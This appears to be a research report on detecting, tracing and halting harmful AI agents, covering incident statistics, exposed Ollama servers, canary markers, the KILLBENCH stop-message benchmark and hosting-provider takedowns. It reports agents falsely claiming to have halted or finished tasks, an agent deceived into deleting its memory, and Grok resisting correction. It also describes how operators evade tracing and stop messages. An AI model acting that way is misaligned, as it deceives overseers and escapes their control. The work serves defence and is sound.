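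In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts only interruptions, so withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016 and then went back on patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the incident as having no stop. The deletion of MJ Rathbun would be hard to classify under this rule, because the attack post had appeared long before but the agent was still active.

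The other 241 systems came to a halt in five ways. The last column adds whom a victim would need to reach.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops | Who has to be within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 | 32% | The developer or the organisation using the system |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% | An agency, and someone to receive its order |
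| A court order | 41 | 17% | A court, and someone whom the order binds |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% | The platform or provider |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% | Nobody, if the cutoff works by itself |

In a typical private decision, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. The best-known agency order grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The operators in these cases could be identified and located, and most had reputations or licences to lose.

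Cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers are the closest match for an agent whose operator is missing. They account for 34 of the 1,213 incidents, less than 3%. In one, the provider acted even though no legal mechanism could have compelled it. The categories record what stopped a system, not what people attempted, so the low number doesn't show that such cutoffs fail when tried. The categories also don't distinguish a missing operator from one who refused, or open weights from closed.

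### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

Perez examined why 972 of the incidents had no stop. He found none in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but he classified 506 as lacking the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 as lacking the technology.

His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was set up to suspend it, and it stayed in use for years. The security robot is an example of missing technology, because nobody had built a system that could recognise such a hazard in time.

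The balance is different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. Where something needed to stop an agentic system was missing, it was technology in 30 cases and authority in only five. Perez concludes that the means to stop an autonomous system are usually missing. That conclusion leaves out the incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. The table includes them, with the numbers of stopped systems and unused stops calculated from his percentages and totals.

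| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Of the 82 agentic systems that nobody stopped, 47 could have been stopped by means already available. Only 30 kept running because the technology to stop them was missing. MJ Rathbun fits the larger group, since for six days both the operator and GitHub could have interrupted it. For an agent like that, a duty to act on complaints might help more than a new shutdown mechanism.

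However, most of these agentic systems were not software agents. Perez's definition includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping one. A driverless car also has a known manufacturer and location, which a hidden software agent lacks.

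Agentic systems, which have more autonomy, were stopped more often than other systems (32% against 18%). The difference remained when Perez took the type of harm into account. He suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines or that the machines may be more dangerous, but says the data cannot show which. Resistance to being stopped appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

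### How far to trust the counts

Two models can agree without being right, and they did not always agree. They gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Because most incidents had no stop, even coders who guessed would often have matched. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

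κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. The models agreed 80% of the time on what stopped the system. A kappa of 0.46 means that about 63% agreement was expected by chance, so the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Perez points out that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates, as it does here.

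The disputed cases do not weaken the main result, because Perez's rules kept the no-stop figure low. Deciding those cases the other way would raise it from 80% to about 86%. The finding also holds among the incidents on which both models agreed from the start. But both models could make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five.

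The finding about missing legal authority is weaker. Perez has no agreement rate for the choice between missing authority and missing technology, and one of his coding rules strongly affects the result. He coded deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority because he considered a legal duty and a cross-border remedy to be the main things missing. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance would code many of these incidents as missing technology. Perez had not planned the breakdown by autonomy, and it uses the labels on which the models agreed least.

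The incident reports can also be wrong. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article about the attack on Shambaugh and admitted that AI had fabricated quotations attributed to him. A coder who relied on that article would have started from false evidence, and a second model reading the same text might not have noticed.

The database also depends on what people choose to report. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes attract more reports than quiet failures. Perez notes that successful stops are less likely to appear if they prevent harm unnoticed. For example, an inference provider that closes a suspicious account before its agent does damage may have no reason to announce it. The 80% therefore covers only harms that became public, and the share of all harmful agents that somebody stops could be considerably higher than the database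 suggests.

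## Measurements of open-weight models running outside any provider

Some researchers scan the internet for machines that run models, rather than starting from reported harms. They send a short request to every public address and count the addresses that respond the way a model server would. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

After an ordinary installation, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Changing one setting can expose it to the internet, and so can following the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a popular tool for packaging server software. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models, delete them or load others.

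### How many servers answer

The largest count comes from *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys. The study recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of these hosts produced most of the activity, and 36% appeared only once.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked Ollama's default network port at every IPv4 address daily for the year ending February 13, 2026. When Ollama answered, they requested its version and list of models, but they never sent the models a prompt. They found Ollama at 152,137 addresses over the year but at only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses answered on five days or fewer. The yearly total counts some machines more than once because a machine's address can change.

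*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a newer scan by the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. The two teams may have searched differently, so the lower count doesn't show that exposure has halved.

| Team | Period | Ollama servers found | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total | China, with a little over 30% |
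| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total, 16,059 on the last day | China 29%, US 22%, Germany 9% |
| Rapid7 | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Germany 17%, China 15%, US 14% |

China's share in the first row comes from The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). Xu and colleagues weighted their country shares by the number of days each address responded.

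Exposure of AI software in general has grown. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys counted 164,088 addresses running any of 44 AI-related products in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. Censys's figures can shift, however, as Cybersecurity Dive cited a count of 183,000 for October 2025 from a preview of the same Censys report.

### Home connections and rented servers

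SentinelLABS gives two estimates of the share of hosts on home connections, where no cloud company can switch them off. When the researchers classified hosts by network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When they sorted the same hosts into broader groups, 32% were on telecom or residential networks, the same share as for the largest cloud companies.

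Xu and colleagues looked up the hostname registered for each address and found names typical of home connections for only 6%, but 57% of the addresses had no hostname, so the true share could be much higher. The 56% from SentinelLABS is probably too high, because telecom companies also sell business lines and server space. The evidence suggests that a sizeable minority, and possibly a majority, are on home connections.

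Rented servers are easier to trace. Ten cloud and hosting companies, led by Alibaba Cloud, accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations. The researchers recommend that such companies find and warn customers who have an open Ollama port, because so many servers come and go that a single round of warnings to individual owners would soon be out of date.

Many owners also neglect their servers. For each of five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version older than the fix. By the last day, at most 2.9% had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Owners who never update their servers may also not notice a stranger's agent using them.

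### Why an open server is not a harmful agent

More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running code or contacting another service. SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most severe risk when a server is open to everyone. Ollama lists the capability when a model's prompt format has a place for tools, so the figure measures how many hosts have models that can write such requests. An agent program has to carry out the requests, and the scan can't show whether one is connected.

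Many of the models are also too small to direct a capable agent. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often has 135 million parameters, and by January 2026 about 6,400 servers a day, roughly two in five, listed it. Other listed models may not work at all. In an earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two harmless questions to about 10,600 servers, and only 1,500 answered either one.

Some open servers depend on a provider. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the servers in the Rapid7 scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If a server's owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that model at the owner's expense, and Ollama could cut off access to it. Rapid7 doesn't know how many servers were signed in, because it didn't send the models any requests.

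Scanners also miss private machines, because home routers and company firewalls normally block incoming connections. An agent doesn't need incoming connections, since its program can call a model on the same computer and connect out to the sites it acts on. If the agent that submits password-stealing code ran this way on its operator's own hardware, it would appear in none of these counts.

Xu and colleagues left out servers on other ports, servers with the newer IPv6 addresses and other model-serving programs. Censys found more than a quarter of its Ollama servers on other ports. If the same share applied to Xu and colleagues' count from their last day, the total would exceed 21,000. The scans are therefore a rough guide to how many model servers a stranger could hijack, but they don't measure how many agents run on their operators' own hardware.

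Counting agent programs comes closer to counting agents. Pogorelec reports that Censys found two exposed control panels for OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun, in January 2026 and 85,478 on April 7. But these agents may use closed models, and an exposed control panel isn't evidence that the agent does harm.

### Strangers who use other people's servers

Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 55%. The signs included models loaded from unfamiliar addresses, and names that somebody had apparently left as markers. Some markers from June were still there in November. Such traces show that an outsider could give the server commands, but not that an agent ever used the server.

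In one case, researchers directly observed an agent's calls to its model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the security company Sysdig saw a person use an open Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. The model made the decisions as the tool examined a target, chose among known weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours and returned two days later. Every target was on a private practice network. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose but considers the use of the server illegal either way.

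The owner of a hijacked model server can end such calls immediately by closing the port. Recorded calls can also be rich evidence, because this tool sent its full instructions with each one. But the agent program ran elsewhere and needed only another model to continue. It had requested at least seven by name, both commercial and open-weight. Clark also points out that an owner who has left a server open is usually not watching it.

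*Bring Your Own Agent*, by Zenity Labs, describes similar activity in March 2026, when an outsider connected an open Ollama server to more than 150 hacking tools. Zenity's sensors blocked a separate attempt to attack a real target. Criminals also sell access to open servers. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security investigated a group that searched for these servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. Shutting down such a reseller could cut off many agents at once, at least until their operators found another source.

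### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Malware can also call an open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information and documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

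Anyone can download this model, but the attackers used a hosted copy through Hugging Face. Hugging Face could therefore revoke the access keys in the malware and search its records for other requests made with them. Revoking the keys would stop infected computers from getting new commands from the model. The attackers would still have the documents they had already stolen, and could release a new version of the malware with new keys or a different provider.

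PromptLock did not rely on a provider to run its model. It used gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's two open-weight models, through Ollama to write its scripts. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. Researchers at New York University then identified it as a prototype they had built for a study, and ESET updated its account. PromptLock is evidence that the design is feasible, but not that criminals have used it.

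OpenAI developed the model but had no account to close. ESET noted that an attacker could connect a victim's network to an Ollama server elsewhere. A cloud company or an unwitting owner might shut that server down. If the attacker owned the server, the victim could still block the connection, but no provider could stop the model.

LAMEHUG, malware used in a real attack, depended on a company that could have cut it off. One case doesn't show that most attackers work this way. Malware that uses a provider may also be easier for investigators to discover, because it leaves records with that company.

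### How much memory a model needs

An operator who wants to avoid inference providers needs a machine with enough memory. The requirement is approximately:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the size by three quarters but lowers quality somewhat. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model formats on the hosts it studied used 4 bits. At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes (GB), 120 billion take up 60 GB and a trillion take up 500 GB.

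Working memory grows with the length of the text that the model has to keep in view, which for an agent includes its instructions and the record of events so far. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, gpt-oss-20b stores two sets of 8 × 64 numbers in each of its layers, at two bytes per number:

2 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 bytes

Twelve of the model's 24 layers keep these numbers for the whole text, and the rest keep them only for the last 128 tokens, which takes almost no memory. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, working memory comes to 12 × 2,048 × 131,072 bytes, or about 3.2 GB. The larger gpt-oss-120b has 18 layers that keep the numbers for the whole text, so it needs about 4.8 GB. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores a compressed version that takes about 9 GB for a text of the same length.

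| Size of model | Parameters at 4 bits | Working memory for 131,072 tokens | Total | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 billion | 10 GB | 3 GB | 13 GB | Home computer with a 16 to 24 GB graphics card |
| About 120 billion | 60 GB | 5 GB | 65 GB | Workstation with one 80 GB processor |
| About a trillion | 500 GB | 9 GB | 509 GB | Rack server with eight 80 GB processors |

Actual requirements are somewhat higher because developers leave parts of a model uncompressed and the software also needs memory. An operator can reduce them by keeping part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower, or by compressing the model further. A trillion-parameter model may therefore run on a machine that costs much less than a rack server, but too slowly for many uses.

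Running many agents takes more memory even if they share one copy of the model, because each keeps its own record in working memory. Ten agents using gpt-oss-120b with records of maximum length would need 48 GB for the records and 60 GB for the model, which exceeds the workstation's 80 GB. The operator would have to shorten the records, make the agents take turns or find another machine.

Hardware therefore limits which hosting arrangements an operator can choose. Commey (2026) makes a similar point in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arguing that the very large model Kimi K3 becomes useful to someone only once they have what they need to run it. A person with a gaming computer can run a 20-billion-parameter agent without a provider. Most people who want to run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed would have to rent servers or buy access from an inference provider.

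### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, including those too large for a home computer, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In August 2025, it had estimated that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier.

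An operator who avoided providers therefore gave up some capability, but less than a year's progress on Epoch's measures. The gap may have been wider for agents, because Epoch relied on benchmark scores and developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Both estimates also predate 2026 models, so they are weak evidence about the present gap.

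## Experiments on tracing an agent and stopping it from outside

An internet scan can find a model server, but it cannot connect that server to the agent that harmed a particular victim. Researchers have tested two methods that rely on the agent reading text an outsider controls. Chocron and colleagues use the text to trace an agent to the account behind it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether text on a web page can make a visiting agent halt.

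### From a planted marker to an account

In the tracing protocol, victims report the harm to an authority, such as a police agency or a company, that has registered with the inference provider in advance. The authority then contacts the provider, which can check who is asking and keep a record of each request. This protects the provider's customers from strangers who want to unmask them.

The authority plants a marker, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary, in something the agent is about to read. In the simplest case, the marker is a random string of letters and digits. The agent program passes the text to the model, so the provider's log contains the marker, the time and the account that made the call. The authority tells the provider what to look for and when the agent read it. The provider searches only the sessions active around that time, finds the one containing the marker and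 looks up its account. The provider can then act on the account or, where the law allows, give the details to the authority.

Suppose the agent that submits password-stealing code gets its open-weight model from an inference provider. The maintainer who found the hidden function reports it to a national cybersecurity agency. With the agency's help, the maintainer replies to the agent's next submission and asks it to put a made-up ticket number in the description. The agent program fetches the reply and sends it to the model. The agency then asks inference providers to search calls from around that time for the number, and one provider finds it.

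The agency has to ask several providers because it doesn't know which one the agent uses. The search fails if that provider hasn't joined the scheme or keeps no record of its customers' prompts. If the provider sells through a reseller, the match leads to the reseller's account, and the reseller then has to search its own records.

An agent that never reads replies is harder to mark, because the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, place a marker there and set up an alert for when the agent reads it. This is easiest if the agent keeps returning to one place or works down a list. Chocron and colleagues tested markers on web pages they controlled, but not with agents whose next move was uncertain.

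### Markers for an operator who rewrites the text

A malicious operator's program can rewrite incoming text before the model receives it, which may destroy a random string in it. The authority can instead use properties of the text's meaning, such as a recurring topic, a manner of speaking or the apparent purpose of a web page. It picks k properties at random from a catalogue and writes text with all of them. The provider uses a classifier to detect these properties in the sessions and reports a match if a session has at least m of the k.

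The revised version of the paper uses a catalogue of 28 properties for web pages. Suppose the authority picks 7 of them, and the operator's rewriting removes 14 of the 28 without knowing which ones the authority picked. The chance that at least m of the 7 survive is:

P = [C(14, m) × C(14, 7 − m) + … + C(14, 7) × C(14, 0)] / C(28, 7)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. P is 96% if the provider requires two properties for a match and 19% if it requires five. A low m makes tracing harder to evade, but it also makes more unrelated sessions match by coincidence.

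Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For the conversation test, a small open-weight model wrote conversations for 21 harmless scenarios and 21 malicious ones, including scams and harassment. The web test used 10,000 real pages. In the hacking test, an agent running on the open-weight Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into 15 practice websites while a second copy of the model rewrote the websites' responses. The hacking results in the table come from the revised paper, and the others come from the original May 2026 version.

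| Test | Marker | Found in unchanged text | Found after rewriting | Unrelated sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | One random string | About 100% | About 21% | About 0% |
| Conversations | 20 properties, at least 7 needed | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 properties, at least 3 needed | Nearly 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 properties, at least 5 needed | 100% | 84% to 97% | 4% |

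The 84% is for a rewriting program that had the whole catalogue, and the 97% for one that did not.

At a busy provider, even a low false-match rate flags many innocent sessions. If 10,000 sessions are active in the search window, a 1% rate produces about 100 false matches and a 4% rate about 400. Chocron and colleagues therefore have the provider rank the matches and give its staff a short list, rather than act automatically. A second marker would help. If coincidental matches were independent, only about one of the 100 innocent sessions would match again, although an innocent conversation on a similar subject might well match both times. The web result, no false matches in 7,000 pages, looks better but is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or four innocent sessions in 10,000.

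The paper's main argument against evasion is that it damages the operator's own agent. In an early version of the hacking test, the markers were random identifiers in places such as file names and page headers. A rewriting program that tried to remove them cut the agent's success from 23 of 45 attempts to 4 of 45, because it also removed information the agent needed. The later test, which used properties of meaning as markers, gives this argument less support. The agent solved 46% of the exercises without markers or rewriting, and anywhere from 21% to 50% with markers alone, so the test was too noisy to show how much rewriting reduced the agent's success. The rewriting program also ran on a small model, and a better one might do less damage.

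Chocron and colleagues measured search speed on up to 13,000 test sessions and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. This suggests the search would be practical for a provider. But no real provider searched its logs in these experiments, so they don't show how many innocent customers a search of real traffic would wrongly flag.

### What a match reveals, and where there is nothing to search

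If the example agent runs on its operator's own hardware, the maintainer's reply still reaches the model, but the only log is on the operator's machine. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud company usually cannot search for the ticket number without examining the customer's machine. The owner of a hijacked model server may have recorded the calls, as Sysdig did when it watched an attack tool use an open server. Those records contain the network address the calls came from, but no customer account.

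Even in the provider-served arrangement, the protocol leads only to an account, which the operator may have opened under an invented name. The provider can still suspend the account or act against it in other ways, and can forward a stop request to whoever reads the account's mail. The police would need other evidence to find the operator. The provider may have the addresses from which the operator logged in, payment records and other accounts that share the same details. The stablecoin payments in the example would leave a wallet address rather than a name.

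The log may also show the maintainer whether the operator is malicious, because an agent usually sends its instructions to the model with each call. If those instructions include hiding a password-stealing function in every submission, the operator is malicious. If they are for ordinary bug fixes and the request for a hidden function came later from a web page, somebody probably hijacked an honest company's agent.

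The operator may also have used an innocent person's name on the account or stolen another customer's access key, in which case the account details are accurate but identify a second victim. Revoking the stolen key would stop the agent's calls, while closing the account would also interrupt the customer's legitimate work. In all these cases, a match is more useful for deciding where to cut off the model than for deciding whom to prosecute.

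### Text that asks an agent to halt

Tracing depends on a company that keeps logs. A stop message on a website does not, so it could in principle reach an agent in any of the four hosting arrangements, including own-hardware. But the model must comply with a stop message for it to work, whereas a marker only has to reach the model.

Lee and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses seven test websites and covers eight kinds of harmful task: producing biased content, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity, misinformation, collecting personal data, writing divisive posts and scanning websites for weaknesses. Each of the 550 harmful requests uses one of ten known jailbreaks to keep the model from refusing, because an agent that refuses at the start never reaches the stop message. The benchmark also has 250 harmless tasks,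 which test how the stop messages affect legitimate agents.

The researchers placed a message on the second page that each agent visited. They compared four kinds:

- a command that claims to come from the agent's own platform;
- AutoGuard, a text selected by testing 100 candidates on other models, which tries to persuade the model that its task is unauthorised;
- a legal notice that forbids automated access and cites computer-misuse laws;
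- a string of apparently meaningless characters, optimised on a small open-weight model to trigger refusals.

Some agents refused before they reached the message, so Lee and colleagues leave them out of the main measure:

stop rate = share halted on reading the message / (1 − share that had already refused)

With the command, for example, GPT-5.2 halted on reading the message in 72.4% of all attempts and had already refused in 25.1%. Its stop rate excludes those refusals, so it is 0.724 / 0.749, or about 97%. An agent that carried out part of the task before halting does not count as a success.

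The table gives the stop rates for agents that read web pages as text and had no special instructions from their operator about stop messages.

| Model | Weights | Command | AutoGuard | Legal notice | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 97% | 83% | 73% | 11% |
| Grok-4.3 | Closed | 89% | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 45% | 48% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | Open | 20% | 22% | 3% | 1% |

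The two closed models halted far more often than the two open-weight ones. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it processes a web page, so the gap must come from other differences, such as size or training. Two models of each kind are too few to tell which. The open models also differed from each other. The command stopped Qwen in 76% of cases when the agent could see the pages as well as read them.

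Results for cybercrime, the category closest to the running example, were worse for the open models. AutoGuard stopped GPT-5.2 in 89% of these cases and Grok in 73%, but Qwen in 14% and Gemma in none. The researchers had developed AutoGuard on the last three kinds of task in their list, and it apparently transferred poorly to cybercrime on the open models. The command stopped these models more often, Qwen in 38% of cases and Gemma in 52%. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 requests.

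Some of the halts might also have happened without a message. GPT-5.2 finished 38% of the tasks when it saw no message but 58% when it saw the optimised string, and Qwen finished 61% and 91%. A message that does almost nothing shouldn't make an agent more persistent, so the two sets of runs may not be comparable. But when AutoGuard halted the agents in the table, their written reasoning cited the message in 88% to 93% of cases, which is good evidence that most of those halts were responses to it.

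### What stop messages do to harmless agents

Lee and colleagues tested harmless tasks only with GPT-5.2. Without a message, the agent completed 79% of them.

| Message | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Optimised string | 48% |
| AutoGuard | 22% |
| Legal notice | 2% |
| Command | 1% |

The command therefore works almost as a general ban on agents. AutoGuard blocks less harmless work, but still nearly three quarters of it. The optimised string blocks the least harmless work and stops the fewest malicious agents.

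These losses limit where a website can use such messages. If the code-hosting site in the example put AutoGuard on every page, it would disrupt many of the honest companies whose agents fix bugs there. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. But the example agent does its damage on the page for submitting changes, which the honest companies' agents also use. A project such as Matplotlib, which accepts no contributions without human involvement, might still accept the disruption.

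### When the operator controls the weights, instructions and program

The operator of an open-weight model can change its weights. KILLBENCH includes a version of Qwen3.5 that someone altered to remove its refusals and then published. It began every harmful task without objection. The legal notice stopped it in 0.2% of cases and the optimised string in none, but the command still worked in 36% and AutoGuard in 39%. Removing a model's refusals evidently doesn't make it ignore everything it reads on a web page. But this model wasn't altered to ignore stop messages, so we can infer little from this result about an operator who retrains a model to do that.

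Lee and colleagues found that instructions made more difference. When the operator had told agents in advance not to obey such messages, AutoGuard's stop rate fell from 74% to 32% for Grok, from 83% to 19% for GPT-5.2, from 48% to 13% for Qwen and from 22% to 1% for Gemma. The command's stop rate for Grok fell even further, from 89% to 6%. With these instructions in place, no message stopped either open-weight model in more than 14% of cases. Even an operator who uses a closed model and cannot change its weights can write such instructions. The benchmark did not combine hostile instructions with altered weights.

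KILLBENCH did not test what happens when the operator controls the agent program. The researchers used the same program throughout and made sure that every agent that got far enough received the message. They treat their results as upper bounds, because outside the laboratory:

overall stop rate = share of agents that receive the message × share of those that halt

When an agent runs on its operator's own machine, the operator's program determines what the model receives and what happens after the model refuses. An outsider cannot control or measure either. If only half of the agents running on Qwen received AutoGuard, its 48% stop rate would fall to 24%.

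A halt in the benchmark also ends only one attempt at one task. In the running example, the model might refuse to submit code to one project while the program, its keys and its accounts remained ready to use on the next one. The refusal phrase that bystanders posted on MJ Rathbun's pages would have had the same limit.

### An agent that obeyed a stranger

Outsiders have also stopped an agent by deceiving it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the experiment behind Perez's example of an agent that shut itself down for a stranger. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. One of them, Ash, used the same agent program as MJ Rathbun and ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

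A researcher impersonated Ash's owner on the chat service Discord by copying the owner's display name. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There the deception worked, and Ash deleted its memory files.

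A maintainer could not count on repeating this. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the study looked for weaknesses without measuring how common they were. Even if the impersonation worked, an agent that deletes its memory on request may destroy evidence of what it did and for whom.

An agent may also agree to stop without being able to. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the chat server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it kept answering anyone who wrote to it. It could not halt itself, and only an administrator could remove it. Then the real owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and it immediately agreed to stay. In other cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A victim who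 receives confirmation of a shutdown therefore still has to check that the activity has ended.

This kind of obedience is a security flaw that operators have good reason to fix, because the stranger who shut Ash down could just as easily have turned it against its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving each agent its owner's permanent user ID, so that copying the owner's display name no longer works. Whether the operator is honest or malicious, this protects the agent from criminals and also from well-meaning victims who pose as the owner to stop it.

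### Operators who adapt

Chocron and colleagues cite two cases as evidence that even skilled attackers depend on providers. A suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Some determined operators evidently accept the risk of leaving records with a provider, although those records also make such cases easier to discover, as with LAMEHUG.

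A laboratory test usually gives each side one attempt, but a real operator can keep trying. Suppose AutoGuard stops an agent running on Qwen in 48% of attempts, and the agent restarts after each halt. If the attempts were independent, the chance of stopping five in a row would be 0.48^5, or about 2.5%. Repetition helps the tracer, because one match is enough to reveal the account. If each marker had an 84% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of two independent markers would do so is 1 − 0.16^2, or about 97%.

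Real attempts are not independent, however. If an operator's program destroys one marker, it will probably destroy the next one too, and an operator whose agent keeps halting can find out why and change the agent. In these experiments, the rewriting programs and hostile instructions stayed the same, and nobody was defending an agent they cared about with weeks to study each failure. To test how well tracing and stop messages work against such an operator, researchers would need a separate team to run its own agents for weeks and change anything it liked, without telling the people trying to trace or stop them.

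## What cloud hosts and compute providers can do

Stop messages and tracing markers work only if the agent's model reads them. A company that rents out the machine an agent runs on can halt the agent either way, because the company controls the machine's power and network connection. Victims usually contact the company by sending an abuse report, a complaint that one of its customers is doing harm.

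### From a network address to a host

Suppose the operator of the example agent runs both the model and the agent program on one rented server. The maintainer who finds the hidden function sees only an account name. The code-hosting site's logs contain the network address from which the account submitted the code, but the site is unlikely to share those logs with a volunteer. The maintainer may find another address in the code itself, because the hidden function has to send the stolen passwords somewhere.

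The address in the code and the address behind the submissions may lead to different machines. If the maintainer reports the one in the code, its host can shut down the server that collects the passwords. This protects people who have already installed the software, but the agent keeps submitting code to other projects. To stop the agent, the code-hosting site or the police would have to report the address behind the submissions.

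Public registers list the organisation that holds each block of internet addresses, usually with a contact for abuse reports. The holder may not be the host, because it may have leased the block to a smaller company or may run a proxy, which relays traffic from a machine elsewhere. In those cases the report has to pass from one company to the next, and each has to match the address to its own customer. Hosts also reassign addresses, so the report must give the exact time of the activity. Without the malicious code and the relevant log entries, the host's staff would have no evidence beyond the report itself.

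### How a host can respond

The host's staff first work out which customer had the address at that time. They can check whether the machine connected to the code-hosting site when the submission arrived, how old the account is and whether anyone else has complained about it, all without opening the customer's files. Hosts set their own timetables for these reviews, so a victim can't count on an answer by any particular date.

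Some hosts forward complaints to the customer and ask for an explanation. This would warn a malicious operator, so anyone reporting a malicious agent should ask the host not to forward the complaint.

If the staff accept the complaint, they have several ways to act on the server.

| Host's action | Effect on the agent | Effect on evidence | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing connections | It keeps running but cannot reach other services | Memory and disk remain, but the program could delete files | Reopen the connections |
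| Pause a virtual machine | It stops in the middle of its task | Memory and disk remain | Resume the machine |
| Switch the machine off | It stops | The disk remains, but the memory is lost | Restart the machine |
| Close the account and delete its data | It stops, along with the customer's other work | Everything is lost unless the host copies it first | The customer has to start again |

A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. Pausing it is often the best choice because this preserves its memory, which may contain the agent's instructions and the keys to an encrypted disk. A host that rents out whole physical machines usually can't pause them and has to choose between cutting the connection and cutting the power.

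In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the authorities require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and they can renew the request for another 90. The maintainer can't require this, so it helps to alert the police and the host at the same time.

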